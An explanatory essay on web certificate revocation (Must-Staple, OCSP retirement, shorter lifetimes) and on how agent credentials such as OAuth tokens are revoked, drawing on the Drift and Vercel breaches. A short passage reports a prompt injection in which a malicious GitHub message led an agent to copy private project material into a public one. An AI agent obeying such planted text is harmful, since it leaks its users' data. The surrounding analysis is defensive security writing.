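Must-Staple is a form of hard-fail checking that avoids most of the problems browser makers feared. It affects only sites whose owners ask for it. The browser doesn't have to reach the responder, so a hotel's login page would still open if the hotel's server stapled an answer. A short responder outage does no harm while the server has an unexpired answer. If answers last seven days and the server fetches a newly signed one every day, the responder could be down for about six days before visitors were affected.

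This could work only if CAs ran reliable responders, server software fetched answers in time, and browsers enforced the mark.

### Was the web ready in 2018?

Chung and colleagues tested all three groups. They first searched 112.8 million valid certificates, collected on 24 April 2018, for the Must-Staple mark. They found it on 29,709, or about one in 3,800, and Let's Encrypt had issued 97% of these. Only 100 belonged to the million most popular sites.

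To test the responders, the researchers used computers in Oregon, Virginia, São Paulo, Paris, Sydney and Seoul to query 536 of them about 14,634 certificates every hour for over four months. More than a third of the responders had at least one outage, typically for a few hours. On the first day, Comodo's responders failed for two hours, which left the computers in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul without answers for about 163,000 popular sites. Nine of DigiCert's responders failed for five hours in August, but only for the computer in Seoul. Eight responders persistently sent unusable replies, such as a bare "0" or a page of JavaScript.

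A well-run server could have kept working through most of these outages, because the median response was valid for a week. The researchers concluded that the responders needed improvement but would not be an obstacle to Must-Staple.

The browsers did worse. The researchers obtained a Must-Staple certificate for a test site and turned off stapling on its server, so a browser that enforced Must-Staple would refuse to connect. All 16 combinations of browser and operating system they tested asked for a staple, but only Firefox on Windows, Mac, Linux and Android refused the certificate. The other 12, including Chrome, Safari and Firefox on the iPhone, accepted it without sending a query of their own.

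The last test covered Apache and Nginx, two widely used web server programs. The researchers connected each to a responder they controlled and could make fail.

| Situation | Apache 2.4.18 | Nginx 1.13.12 |
|---|---|---|
| The first visitor arrives | Makes the visitor wait while it fetches an answer | Sends no staple |
| The stored answer has expired | Goes on sending it | Fetches a new one |
| The responder is down or returns an error | Discards the stored answer, even if it is still valid | Keeps the stored answer until it expires |

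With Apache, one failed query could leave Firefox users unable to reach a Must-Staple site, even though the server had just discarded an answer that was still valid for days. With Nginx, Firefox could refuse the first connection. A site owner who turned on Must-Staple therefore risked losing Firefox visitors without protecting anyone who used another browser.

Chung and colleagues thought that a few large CAs, browser makers and server developers could fix these problems, but doubted that browser makers would act first. In *The Slow Death of OCSP*, Ristić (2025) writes that Chrome and Safari never enforced the mark, and suggests that poor stapling in Apache and Nginx may have been one reason. Microsoft's web server and a newer one, Caddy, both stapled reliably. But in December 2024 Aas wrote that popular servers still stapled in ways that could take sites offline.

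### From a fresh staple to a fresh certificate

Must-Staple doesn't stop a thief from replaying a "good" answer saved before the revocation. If answers are valid for seven days, the thief can use the certificate for at most seven days after the CA revokes it, even if it wasn't due to expire for another year.

A certificate valid for only seven days sets the same limit without a staple. Browsers already check expiry dates, so nobody has to persuade their makers to enforce anything new. In either case, the CA signs something for the site every week. As Langley pointed out in 2011, the server can download a new certificate automatically, much as it would a staple.

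The comparison holds only if OCSP answers expire as quickly as the certificate would. In 2018, 11 responders gave answers valid for more than a month, and the longest lasted 1,251 days. A thief who stapled that answer could have kept using a revoked certificate for years despite Must-Staple.

Issuing a new certificate also takes more work than issuing a new staple. The CA may have to check again that the applicant controls the domain, and it must submit the certificate to the public logs for browsers to accept it. The repeated check is useful because the domain may have changed hands since the last one, and a staple shows only that the CA has not revoked the certificate.

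### Shorter lifetimes become the rule

The CA/Browser Forum relied on the same equivalence when it rewrote its rules in 2023. It set the maximum lifetime of a "short-lived" certificate at ten days, to match the longest time a browser could rely on a stored OCSP answer or CRL. The vote on the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) closed on 13 July, with 28 CAs in favour and one against. Google, Mozilla and Apple also voted for it. Ristić puts the vote in August, but 17 August was the date of formal adoption. The changes took effect on 15 March 2024:

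- CAs no longer have to offer OCSP.
- They must publish CRLs.
- They do not have to revoke short-lived certificates, or include the address of a CRL or responder in them.

Since 15 March 2026, only certificates valid for seven days or less have counted as short-lived.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a second vote that closed on 11 April 2025, shortened the lifetime of all other public certificates. It also limited how long a CA may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls a domain. Twenty-five CAs voted in favour and five abstained, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla supported it.

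| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The Forum's first rules, which took effect in 2012, had allowed certificates to last five years.

Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. Its default has been 90 days since 2015, and its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) announces a default of 64 days from 10 February 2027. The last 90-day certificate should expire on 11 May that year. The maximum will be 45 days by February 2028, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

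Website owners can already choose much shorter lifetimes. Since January 2026 Let's Encrypt has offered certificates that last 160 hours, or just over six and a half days, to anyone who selects them in their renewal software. Certificates that name an IP address instead of a domain must use this shorter lifetime, because IP addresses change hands more often. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* says Let's Encrypt has no plan to make it the default, since many owners are not ready to renew so often. In July 2026 the vast majority of the certificates Let's Encrypt issued still lasted 90 days. Experience with six-day certificates so far therefore comes mostly from owners who chose them, and who probably already had reliable automation.

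### The retirement of OCSP

Once OCSP became optional, CAs began to drop it. Let's Encrypt stopped putting responder addresses in its certificates on 7 May 2025 and turned off its responders 91 days later, on 6 August, just after the last 90-day certificates with an address had expired.

Google Trust Services announced in *OCSP Support Changes* (2025) that it would leave OCSP information out of most of its certificates from the second half of 2025. It said that signing OCSP answers used a lot of capacity, which could slow certificate replacement in a mass revocation. HARICA, a Greek academic CA, stopped including responder addresses by default on 2 March 2026 but expects to run its responders until May 2027. Its older certificates could last up to 398 days, so it has to support them for much longer than Let's Encrypt did.

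Stapling is declining along with OCSP. Websites can use a stapled OCSP response to deliver the signed timestamps that show a certificate is in the public logs, but Chrome stopped counting timestamps sent this way in May 2026. Fewer than one in ten million connections had relied on them, according to *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (DeBlasio, 2026). Ristić suggests that OCSP may survive in private systems where one organisation controls both ends of the connection and can enforce a hard fail.

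The change left some website operators worse off. In *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, an operator called patch-work complained that renewals had begun to fail because they requested the Must-Staple mark. This operator had set up stapling correctly and now had to undo it because others had not. Patch-work did not accept privacy as a reason for the change either, since Let's Encrypt kept no records of OCSP queries.

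The complaint has some merit. Must-Staple worked for visitors using Firefox, and it let a site owner insist on a hard fail. CRLite doesn't offer that choice, so a copy of Firefox that hasn't yet downloaded the record may accept a revoked certificate that it would once have refused. But in the 2018 tests Must-Staple didn't protect visitors using other browsers, and someone in the thread noted that Safari on the iPad still ignored it.

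Patch-work also worried about how much data browsers would have to download, a problem CRLite has largely solved. A more serious objection was that email and many other services also use certificates, and not every program can manage revocation lists. HARICA likewise warned that some older software insists on an OCSP check and may stop working. Such programs need either a shared tool like upki or certificates that expire too quickly to need revocation.

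### How long a stolen certificate stays useful

The exposure window depends on the certificate's remaining lifetime and on whether the browser learns of the revocation:

- If the browser does not check, the exposure window is the certificate's remaining lifetime.
- If it does check, the exposure window is the remaining lifetime or the publication delay plus the caching delay, whichever is shorter.

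The publication delay is the time the issuer takes to announce the revocation. The caching delay is how much longer a browser may keep using older information. A soft-fail browser counts as not checking if an attacker can block its queries.

For CRLite, the two delays add up to at most a day and a half, not counting the time Mozilla needs to build the update. The table's figures also apply only if the record already covers the certificate.

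| Certificate | Does the browser check? | Revoked just after issue | Revoked halfway through its life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | No | 90 days | 45 days |
| 45 days | No | 45 days | 22.5 days |
| 160 hours | No | 6.7 days | 3.3 days |
| 90 days | Yes, with CRLite | Up to 1.5 days | Up to 1.5 days |

A 160-hour certificate greatly helps a user whose browser doesn't learn of the revocation. But for a Firefox user with up-to-date CRLite data, a stolen 160-hour certificate could be dangerous for longer than a stolen 90-day one. The CA doesn't have to revoke the short-lived certificate, and if it doesn't, CRLite can't flag it and the danger lasts until it expires. A CA could protect both users by revoking short-lived certificates anyway, which the rules allow.

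However, the exposure window starts only when someone decides to revoke, and many thefts never lead to that decision. After Heartbleed, most owners of exposed certificates did not revoke them, and some of those certificates remained valid for years. Six-day certificates would all have expired within a week of the bug's announcement, even if their owners did nothing.

That would have helped only if the owners changed their keys, and many owners keep the old key when they replace a certificate. Langley said it was an advantage that a site could renew its certificate every few days without changing the key. Keeping the key is safe when the owner knows of a theft and stops using the key, but frequent renewal does not protect against an unnoticed theft unless the key changes too.

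Short lifetimes also make CAs' mistakes easier to clean up. DigiCert's mass revocation in 2024 took more than five days. If the affected certificates had lasted only 160 hours, all of them would have expired within 160 hours of DigiCert fixing the fault. DigiCert would not have had to negotiate a mass revocation, and customers' software would have replaced the certificates on its normal schedule.

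### If attacks take minutes, does 45 days help?

Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) gives two security reasons for the change: shorter lifetimes limit the scope of a compromise and make revocation more efficient. Huston, who calls certificate revocation "same-week service in a nanosecond world", finds this reasoning hard to follow. He argues that attackers now finish their work in minutes, so 45 days is much the same as 90, and seven days is probably much the same as 45.

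He is right about a thief who uses a key immediately. That attack would be over before a six-day certificate expired or before CRLite's next update. But a stolen key is useful only to someone who can also intercept a victim's traffic, and a thief may have to wait for that chance or find a buyer who already has it.

Suppose thieves steal ten keys a day, nobody notices, and every site changes its key only when its certificate expires. On average, a stolen key works for half the certificate's lifetime. About 450 stolen keys would work at any given time with 90-day certificates, 225 with 45-day certificates, and 33 with 160-hour certificates. Halving the lifetime halves the number of usable stolen keys, but does not help the victims of a quick attack.

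It is hard to know which kind of attack matters more. Huston gives no figures for attacks with stolen web keys, and Ristić notes that we rarely hear of such attacks.

The CA/Browser Forum also had reasons for shorter certificate lifetimes that don't depend on how fast thieves work. A certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less reliable with time. If someone obtains a 90-day certificate and sells the domain the next day, they could impersonate the new owner for 89 days. A 45-day certificate would cut this to 44. The Forum also wanted to limit the effects of certificates issued in error and to let the web switch quickly to new cryptography if someone found a weakness in the old. Shorter lifetimes should also make revocation lists smaller.

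Parts of Huston's case were out of date when he published it in April 2026. He wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had put into practice Langley's idea of certificates that last a few days, but Let's Encrypt had offered them since January. A reader recalled that VeriSign had issued 48-hour certificates for early mobile phones in the late 1990s. Huston also described CRLs as optional for CAs, although they had been compulsory for two years.

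Huston says Firefox sends OCSP queries and uses CRLite only for larger CAs, which seems to describe older versions. But he tested a recent version, Firefox 148, along with Chrome and Safari, about 48 hours after revoking his own certificate, and all three still accepted it. Chrome's result was expected because its list covers only a small share of revocations. Firefox should normally have received the revocation by then. Huston does not report whether his copy had downloaded the CRLite record, without which Firefox could not have detected the revocation. The test shows that browsers can still accept a revoked certificate after two days, but one certificate is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

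Huston would rather put websites' public keys in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and protect them with DNS's own signatures. DNS entries come with a limit on how long other computers may store them, often only hours, so computers that obey the limit would soon stop using a replaced key. But an attacker who controls the victim's connection could replay an old entry until its signature expired, often days or weeks after signing. The DNS design therefore needs short-lived signatures for the same reason that the web needs short-lived certificates.

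### Depending on renewal

Browsers warn users away from a site whose certificate has expired, so short-lived certificates are a hard-fail system. A site's margin for error is the time between its first attempt to renew and the old certificate's expiry. Langley thought that nobody would care if a CA were down for six hours, and that only an outage lasting days would cause trouble.

Recent outages mostly support him. On 16 December 2025, a faulty network change stopped Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates for 45 minutes, according to its *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025). *Let's Encrypt Is Down. Renewals Are Next* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Let's Encrypt halted issuance for 2 hours and 28 minutes on 8 May 2026 because some of its intermediate certificates lacked a required entry. Google Trust Services stopped issuing for nearly ten hours on 17 February 2026, according to a summary by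 aloknnikhil in *Google Trust Services Incident*. The Google Trust Services status page (2026) lists another incident affecting issuance, which began on 3 December 2026 and was still open two days later, though the service may have been only partly affected.

A site that renews a 160-hour certificate halfway through its life has 80 hours to spare, which is longer than any of these incidents has lasted so far. With a 24-hour certificate, it would have only 12 hours. After a ten-hour halt, some sites would have about two hours left, and every other customer of the CA would be trying to renew at the same time. A CA's longest likely outage therefore limits how short its certificates can safely be. Agent tokens that last five minutes need an issuer that is almost never down.

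More frequent renewal also means more work for the CA. A site that replaces a 90-day certificate every 60 days needs about six a year. If it replaced a 160-hour certificate every 80 hours, it would need about 110, or 18 times as many. The CA saves some effort by no longer signing OCSP responses.

For many sites, the weakest part of the process is probably their own setup. One forum user, patch-work, renewed certificates with a weekly job, and changes to the domain's records were slow to reach all of its DNS servers, so the whole process could take two weeks. That is workable with a 90-day certificate but impossible with a six-day one, and patch-work did not want to check every week whether something had broken. Others on the forum replied that renewal software should try twice a day, that a faster DNS provider could handle the records needed for renewal, and that six-day certificates were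 optional. But the 47-day limit will apply to everyone, and a two-week process would leave little time to recover from a failure.

The CA/Browser Forum expects shorter lifetimes to encourage better automation. Its rules have always required CAs to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, so owners need to be able to replace them that quickly. DigiCert's customers showed that many can't. An owner who replaces a certificate every few days has at least tested the process recently.

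### Attackers who can renew

Expiry stops an attacker only if the attacker can't obtain a new certificate. In October 2026 Google disclosed that attackers had taken over the companies that run the country domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). They changed the DNS records of sites in those domains and used the changed records to obtain certificates for several Google addresses and other large organisations (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains*). Google had no reason to think the CAs had made a mistake.

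Six-day certificates would not have stopped these attackers, who could have renewed them for as long as they controlled the DNS records. Under Huston's proposal, they might not have needed a CA, because whoever runs a country domain can also vouch for false keys in the DNS.

Google responded with revocation. It blocked the certificates in Chrome through its CRLSet and asked the CAs to revoke those for its own domains, to protect people with other browsers. It then searched the public logs, found certificates for other organisations that the same attackers seemed to have targeted, and blocked those too. But it could not guarantee that it had found every affected domain.

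Shorter lifetimes help with the certificates that nobody finds, provided that CAs also repeat their domain checks often. Under the current rules, an attacker who passes a check on the last day of a hijack could in principle use that check to obtain a certificate 200 days later. The certificate could last another 200 days, so the attacker might still impersonate the site 400 days after the owner recovered the domain. From March 2029, CAs will be able to reuse a check for at most 10 days and certificates will last at most 47, which reduces the total to 57 days. With a seven-day certificate, the total would be 17 days.

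## How do agent credentials differ from website certificates?

On the web, the relying party is a browser on someone's phone or laptop, often on an unreliable network. For an agent's credential, the relying party is usually a company's server, and a thief has to present a stolen credential to that server to use it.

### Point by point

| | Website certificate | Agent credential |
|---|---|---|
| Who presents it | The website | The agent, or the software that runs it |
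| Who checks it | The visitor's browser | The service or a tool gateway |
| How many issuers there are | A limited set of CAs that browser makers approve | Potentially one for every service, plus companies' own login systems |
| Whether a full inventory exists | Yes, in public logs | No, each issuer can list only its own |
| Whether a copy is enough | No, a thief also needs the private key | Yes for API keys and bearer tokens, no for key-bound tokens |
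| What the holder can do in a minute | Prove its identity to new visitors | Read, change or export data as fast as the service allows |
| Whether the holder can pass authority on | No, a website can't issue certificates | Often, when one agent gives part of a task to another |

Huston could safely print his certificate in an article, but anyone who reads a published API key can use it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, and 2,117 of these were valid. In a separate analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, 53% relied on API keys or similar fixed tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. The web's latest approach to revocation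 is to shorten certificate lifetimes, but this doesn't help with keys that have no expiry date.

Firefox can check every revocation only because public logs list nearly every certificate. Agent tokens have no such list, but an issuer that checks its own tokens doesn't need one. Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records, issues the tokens for its own service. When it found unusual activity by a connected chat agent called Drift, it worked with Drift's maker to invalidate all of Drift's active tokens, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025). The more serious gap is that a company may not know which apps its employees have connected.

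Agents and thieves can both use a token very quickly. In August 2025, a thief with one of Drift's tokens copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases out of Salesforce in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, according to Cloudflare's logs (Cloudflare, 2025). Even a five-minute token would have lasted long enough. Huston's objection that a 45-day certificate lifetime is little better than a 90-day one when attacks take minutes therefore applies more strongly to agents.

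A website's server holds its own key and acts on its own behalf. In an agent system, as Surapani and colleagues point out, four separate parties may be involved: the user who asks for something, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credential, and the service that receives the call. An agent may also pass some of its access to other agents, so a revocation may have to reach credentials that the original issuer never saw.

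### Where the thief stands

Langley's case against soft-fail rested on the web attacker's position on the victim's network path, where status checks are easy to block.

Now suppose a thief copies the token that lets the receipts assistant read a user's mail. The thief can present it to the mail service from any computer. If the service checks with the issuer whether the token is still active, the query travels between two companies' servers, or stays inside one company if the mail service issues its own tokens. The thief usually has no control over that connection, so once the token has been revoked, the check should catch the thief even if the service soft-fails.

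This is an inference from each party's position on the network, not from measurements of real attacks. It matches the exception Langley made for signed software. He explained on ImperialViolet that a criminal who could previously just email a malicious program would now also have to intercept the victim's OCSP check. Similarly, a token thief who could previously just copy a string of characters would also have to cut a link between data centres, so Langley's exception fits agents better than his main argument does.

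The other ways to get around a revocation check also differ for agents. A web attacker can staple an old "good" answer to a revoked certificate, but someone with a stolen agent token can't supply the answer to a service that queries the issuer directly. The service may still rely on an old answer that it stored itself. Hard-fail is also easier to justify, since a server in a data centre doesn't have to get past a hotel's login page to reach the issuer. During an issuer outage, however, a hard-fail service would stop working for every agent whose token it could not check.

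### Where that argument fails

**The gateway may be cut off from the issuer.** Some tool gateways run inside closed networks or have unreliable connections, and they can lose contact without any attack. On 24 July 2026, an MCP service for Salesforce's marketing software was unavailable for about six hours. Salesforce said that retiring a related service had removed the outbound network access the two shared. Customers saw only failed connections. But a gateway that lost outbound access while still receiving calls could not check tokens with an outside issuer, and it would accept revoked ones if it soft-failed.

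**The check may run on a compromised computer.** In the 2025 "s1ngularity" attack, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to search for them. Such malware can't interfere with a remote service that checks the token. But if a tool gateway on the same laptop does the checking, the malware may be able to block its queries or change its settings, which puts the attacker back in the position that Langley described. Ganesan lists coding agents whose safeguards had this weakness, because files in the code they were working on could turn the safeguards off, and proposes moving keys and checks into a separate program that uses secure hardware. The design has not been fully implemented yet, and it is not meant to stop an attacker with administrator rights.

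**An attacker may target the issuer.** If an issuer's status service is open to the internet, anyone can flood it with requests without intercepting traffic, and soft-fail services would then accept revoked tokens. Someone who breaks into the issuer can do worse by creating new tokens or hiding revocations. A thief with a refresh token and the app's login can request another token, much as a domain hijacker can request another certificate from a CA. Revoking the first token therefore achieves little unless the issuer also revokes the refresh token.

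A status check also can't help when the rightful holder misuses a valid credential. In a 2025 incident Ganesan describes, someone posted a malicious message in a public GitHub project, and an agent that read it copied material from private projects into a public one. The agent's token covered every project its user could reach, and nobody had revoked it, so it would have passed any status check.

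### Why agents can't just use web certificates

Giving each agent a certificate from a public CA would make use of the web's existing rules, logs and revocation, but public CAs are withdrawing the permission an agent would need. A certificate lists its permitted uses in a field called extended key usage. Many public certificates used to permit both server authentication, which proves a website's identity to visitors, and client authentication, which proves a caller's identity to a server. An agent would need client authentication, the use being withdrawn.

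Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires any intermediate certificate that a CA first discloses on or after 15 June 2026 to permit only server authentication. The same rule applies to website certificates issued from 15 March 2027. If a CA breaks either rule, Chrome can stop trusting new certificates from that part of the CA's system 90 days after finding the violation. Chrome originally set the date for website certificates at 15 June 2026, according to Let's Encrypt's *Chrome Root Program v1.6 and Client Certificates*. After Chrome extended the deadline, DigiCert's *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates* gave 1 March 2027 as the company's own cut-off. A certificate issued just before Chrome's deadline can last 200 days, so the last ones that permit both server and client authentication should expire by the end of September 2027.

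Chrome uses its list of trusted CAs only to identify websites. When a site asks a visitor for a client certificate, Chrome sends the certificate and the site decides whether to trust it. Google therefore wants each group of CA certificates in its program to be used only for identifying websites, with other uses moved elsewhere.

Some existing systems will break. *The clientAuth EKU Is Gone from Public TLS Intermediates* (2026) gives the examples of company VPNs and services that identify themselves to each other with public certificates. According to the paper, these failures are easy to miss because the renewal succeeds and the trouble starts only when the new certificate fails to authenticate a client.

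Agents can still use client certificates from a private CA, which Chrome's policy does not cover. But CRLite can't reliably cover private certificates, and the CA/Browser Forum's 24-hour revocation deadline doesn't apply to them, so the organisation running the CA has to set its own deadline and find its own way to tell services about revocations. Even a public certificate would solve only part of the problem, because it proves control of a domain name, while a mail service also has to check whose mailbox the agent may read.

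### The Drift tokens, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent, made by Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It held OAuth tokens for those businesses' accounts at Salesforce and other services so that it could pass on information from the chats. Thieves stole these tokens and used them from their own machines. They didn't need the chat agent, so the same thing could have happened to any connected app.

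Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report from Google's threat researchers, date the known thefts from Salesforce customers to between 8 and 18 August. Together with Salesforce's notices, Cloudflare's account and Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the report gives this sequence:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders enter Salesloft's GitHub account, copy code and explore its systems |
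| Date not published | They reach Drift's cloud servers and take customers' tokens |
| 8 August | First known theft of data from a Salesforce customer |
| 9 August | The intruders use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms the email access and revokes those tokens; Salesforce disconnects Drift and then all other Salesloft apps |
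| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's other apps |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

Detection took much longer than revocation. In its first notice, which Krebs on Security (2025) dates to 20 August, Salesloft said it had detected a problem that day, 12 days after the first known theft. The revocation came the same day, but Cloudflare's data had been stolen three days earlier, so spreading news of the revocation faster would not have saved it. Krebs on Security quotes Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack on a possible reason for the slow detection. He says attacks with legitimate tokens often go unnoticed because the attacker uses only access that someone has already granted.

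Google's confirmation came 19 days after the first known use of the email tokens. On 20 August, Salesloft told customers that the problem affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce, so the email tokens appear to have stayed valid eight days longer than the Salesforce ones. The search software company Elastic received no warning that it was affected, but it checked anyway and found one exposed email account.

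Several parties could revoke access, though none could revoke all of it:

- Salesforce and Google, as issuers, could cancel Drift's tokens for their own services.
- Salesloft, which held the tokens, could end its connections to Salesforce. It later replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which it said invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens.
- A customer's administrator can block an app in Salesforce, which ends its sessions at once, according to Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions*. But administrators first had to know that something was wrong.
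- Customers who had connected Drift to a service with an API key had to revoke the key themselves, in that service's settings. Salesloft could only ask them to do it.

The thefts affected more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Google researcher Tyler McLellan as saying that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. The thieves then searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys. Cancelling Drift's tokens would not have cancelled the credentials in that data. Cloudflare, for example, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support cases and replaced them all, although it saw no sign of misuse.

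The first revocation caused little disruption because customers only had to log in again to reconnect Drift. But it may have come too early, since investigators dated the last suspicious activity to 5 September. Customers who reconnected after 20 August may therefore have put new tokens into a system that the intruders could still reach, although Salesloft said at the time that it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity. Replacing a certificate after Heartbleed before installing the corrected software carried a similar risk.

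The disconnection on 28 August was far more disruptive. Salesforce cut off all of Salesloft's apps as a precaution, though Salesloft had found no malicious activity in any except Drift. For ten days, salespeople's calls and emails no longer appeared in Salesforce, some automated tasks didn't run, and forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Each customer then needed help reconciling its Salesloft and Salesforce records. Drift's chat window was missing from customers' websites for 11 days. Salesloft's other AI agents kept working from data they had copied earlier. That is useful in an outage, but it also shows that revoking a credential doesn't take back what an agent has already read.

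A simpler control, accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own internet addresses, might have stopped many of the logins without any revocation. Salesloft published those addresses, but the tokens also worked when the thieves connected from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides its users' location. Cloudflare now advises companies to restrict connections by address and to tie sessions to a particular client.

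Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) reports that the company disconnected another app, Klue Battlecards, in the same way in June 2026 after detecting unusual activity that may have exposed some customers' data.

### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

Context.ai had offered consumers a workspace where AI agents built documents and could act in users' other accounts. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" when asked for permissions. Vercel itself was not a customer. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant this broad access to its Google Workspace.

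| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer |
| March | Context.ai finds and stops an intrusion into its cloud servers, then shuts them down |
| March | An attacker uses a stolen token to enter the Vercel employee's Google account |
| 10 April | OpenAI reportedly warns a Vercel customer about a leaked API key |
| 19 April | Vercel announces the breach; Context.ai says its users' tokens were probably stolen |
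| 16 October | Vercel closes the incident |

Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 Security Breach* (2026) reports the February infection and traces it to cheat scripts for the game Roblox. Trend Micro treats the attacker's use of the token in March as confirmed but has only one source for OpenAI's warning.

Context.ai detected the intrusion in March but did not recognise the token theft until 19 April, 19 to 49 days later, and then only with information from Vercel. Neither company's account gives the date on which anyone revoked the token, so the time from detection to revocation is unknown. Shutting down the servers would not have cancelled tokens the thieves had already copied.

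Google, as the issuer, could have revoked the token. In principle, the employee, Vercel's administrators or Context.ai could have done so too. But Context.ai didn't know that thieves had taken it, and the others had little reason to suspect an app that Vercel had never bought. If Context.ai had assumed in March that every token on its servers was stolen, as website owners had to assume about their keys after Heartbleed, it could have had them all revoked weeks earlier. That might still have been too late for Vercel, since the attacker was already using the token that month.

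The attacker used the employee's Google account to get into the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems. There they read settings that customers had not marked as sensitive, which could include API keys, database passwords and signing keys. Vercel (2026) told affected customers to replace these secrets immediately and warned that deleting a project or an account would not make the secrets safe. Neither company describes an outage caused by revocation. Context.ai's consumer product had already shut down permanently, and most of the remaining work fell to Vercel's customers, who had to replace credentials that Context.ai had never held.

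The same theft may have affected hundreds of users, so Vercel also published the app's identifier to let other organisations look for it in their own accounts. Each organisation had to search its own records, whereas Google could search public logs for website certificates that the country-domain hijackers had obtained.

### What an issuer can learn about an agent

OCSP queries showed issuers which websites people were opening. Introspection could give an issuer a similar record of an agent's work, because each query identifies a token, the service that received it and the time. This comparison is based on how the queries work, and issuers may not keep such records.

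A single query can reveal more than an OCSP request did. A CA saw an IP address, which several people might share, while a token's issuer normally knows which account the token belongs to. Queries may also be far more frequent. If the receipts assistant makes 600 calls to the mail service in ten minutes and the service checks the token each time, the issuer receives 600 queries. Storing each answer for five minutes reduces that to about two. Either way, the issuer doesn't see which emails the assistant read.

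The privacy risk of checking a credential with its issuer depends on who the issuer is. A mail service that issues its own tokens learns nothing new by checking them, because it already handles every call. A separate issuer, such as a login company that serves many sites, could learn from these checks that someone's assistant contacted a clinic, a bank and a political party on the same afternoon. Without the checks, the issuer would have no part in those exchanges, just as a certificate authority (CA) would have no part in a visit to a website.

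Employers may want this record. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action by an agent to the person who authorised it, and to contest it afterwards. Ganesan's proposed authenticator would log more than introspection reveals, including the action, its target and whether the authenticator allowed it. The authenticator would keep the log, while services and an outside register would receive only a short fingerprint for detecting tampering. Such a log would help a company investigate a theft like Drift's, but a private user might reasonably object if an outside issuer kept one.

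Short-lived tokens don't prevent the issuer from tracking use as well as short-lived certificates do. A website renews its certificate whether or not anyone visits, so the CA learns nothing about visitors from the renewal. If an agent renews a five-minute token only while it is working, the issuer can see when it is active. If the agent has a separate token for each service, the issuer can also see which services it is using. A service could hide individual uses from the issuer by downloading a whole status list and looking up tokens locally, as browsers do with CRLite to hide website visits from CAs.

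## How can a service learn that an agent's credential was withdrawn?

Suppose a user disconnects the receipts assistant. Under RFC 7009, OAuth's standard for revocation, the assistant's software reports this to the issuer, which cancels the token. If the mail service looks up every token in the issuer's records, it will refuse the next call. But many services verify tokens locally by checking only the signature and the dates. Such a service will accept the token until it expires, unless it receives notice of the revocation some other way.

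*Global Token Revocation* is a 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's RFC standards. It would let a company's login system or a security tool ask an issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. If Google had supported such requests, Vercel's administrators could have cancelled the token that Context.ai held, even if they didn't know the token existed, as long as they suspected the employee's account. But the request goes only to the issuer, so a service that verifies tokens locally would still not be notified of the cancellation.

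### Asking the issuer

Introspection is OAuth's counterpart to OCSP. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines it as a query in which a service sends a token to the issuer, which replies "active: true" or "active: false". A positive reply can also include the token's permissions, its expiry time, the app that requested it and the user who approved it. Before replying "active: true", the issuer must make every check that applies, such as whether it has revoked the token and whether the token is meant for the service asking.

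Unlike OCSP, which may report "good" for a certificate that nobody issued, introspection reports a token that the issuer never created as inactive.

A service could also send the issuer the caller's IP address, which Richer suggests the issuer might use to judge whether the right client is presenting the token. Such a check might have exposed the Drift thieves before anyone revoked a token.

The main weakness that introspection shares with OCSP is caching. A service may store an answer to save time, and if the issuer revokes the token while the answer is stored, the service goes on accepting the token. Richer's specification sets no maximum storage time, but if an answer includes an expiry time, the service must not keep the answer past it. Highly sensitive services can turn off caching.

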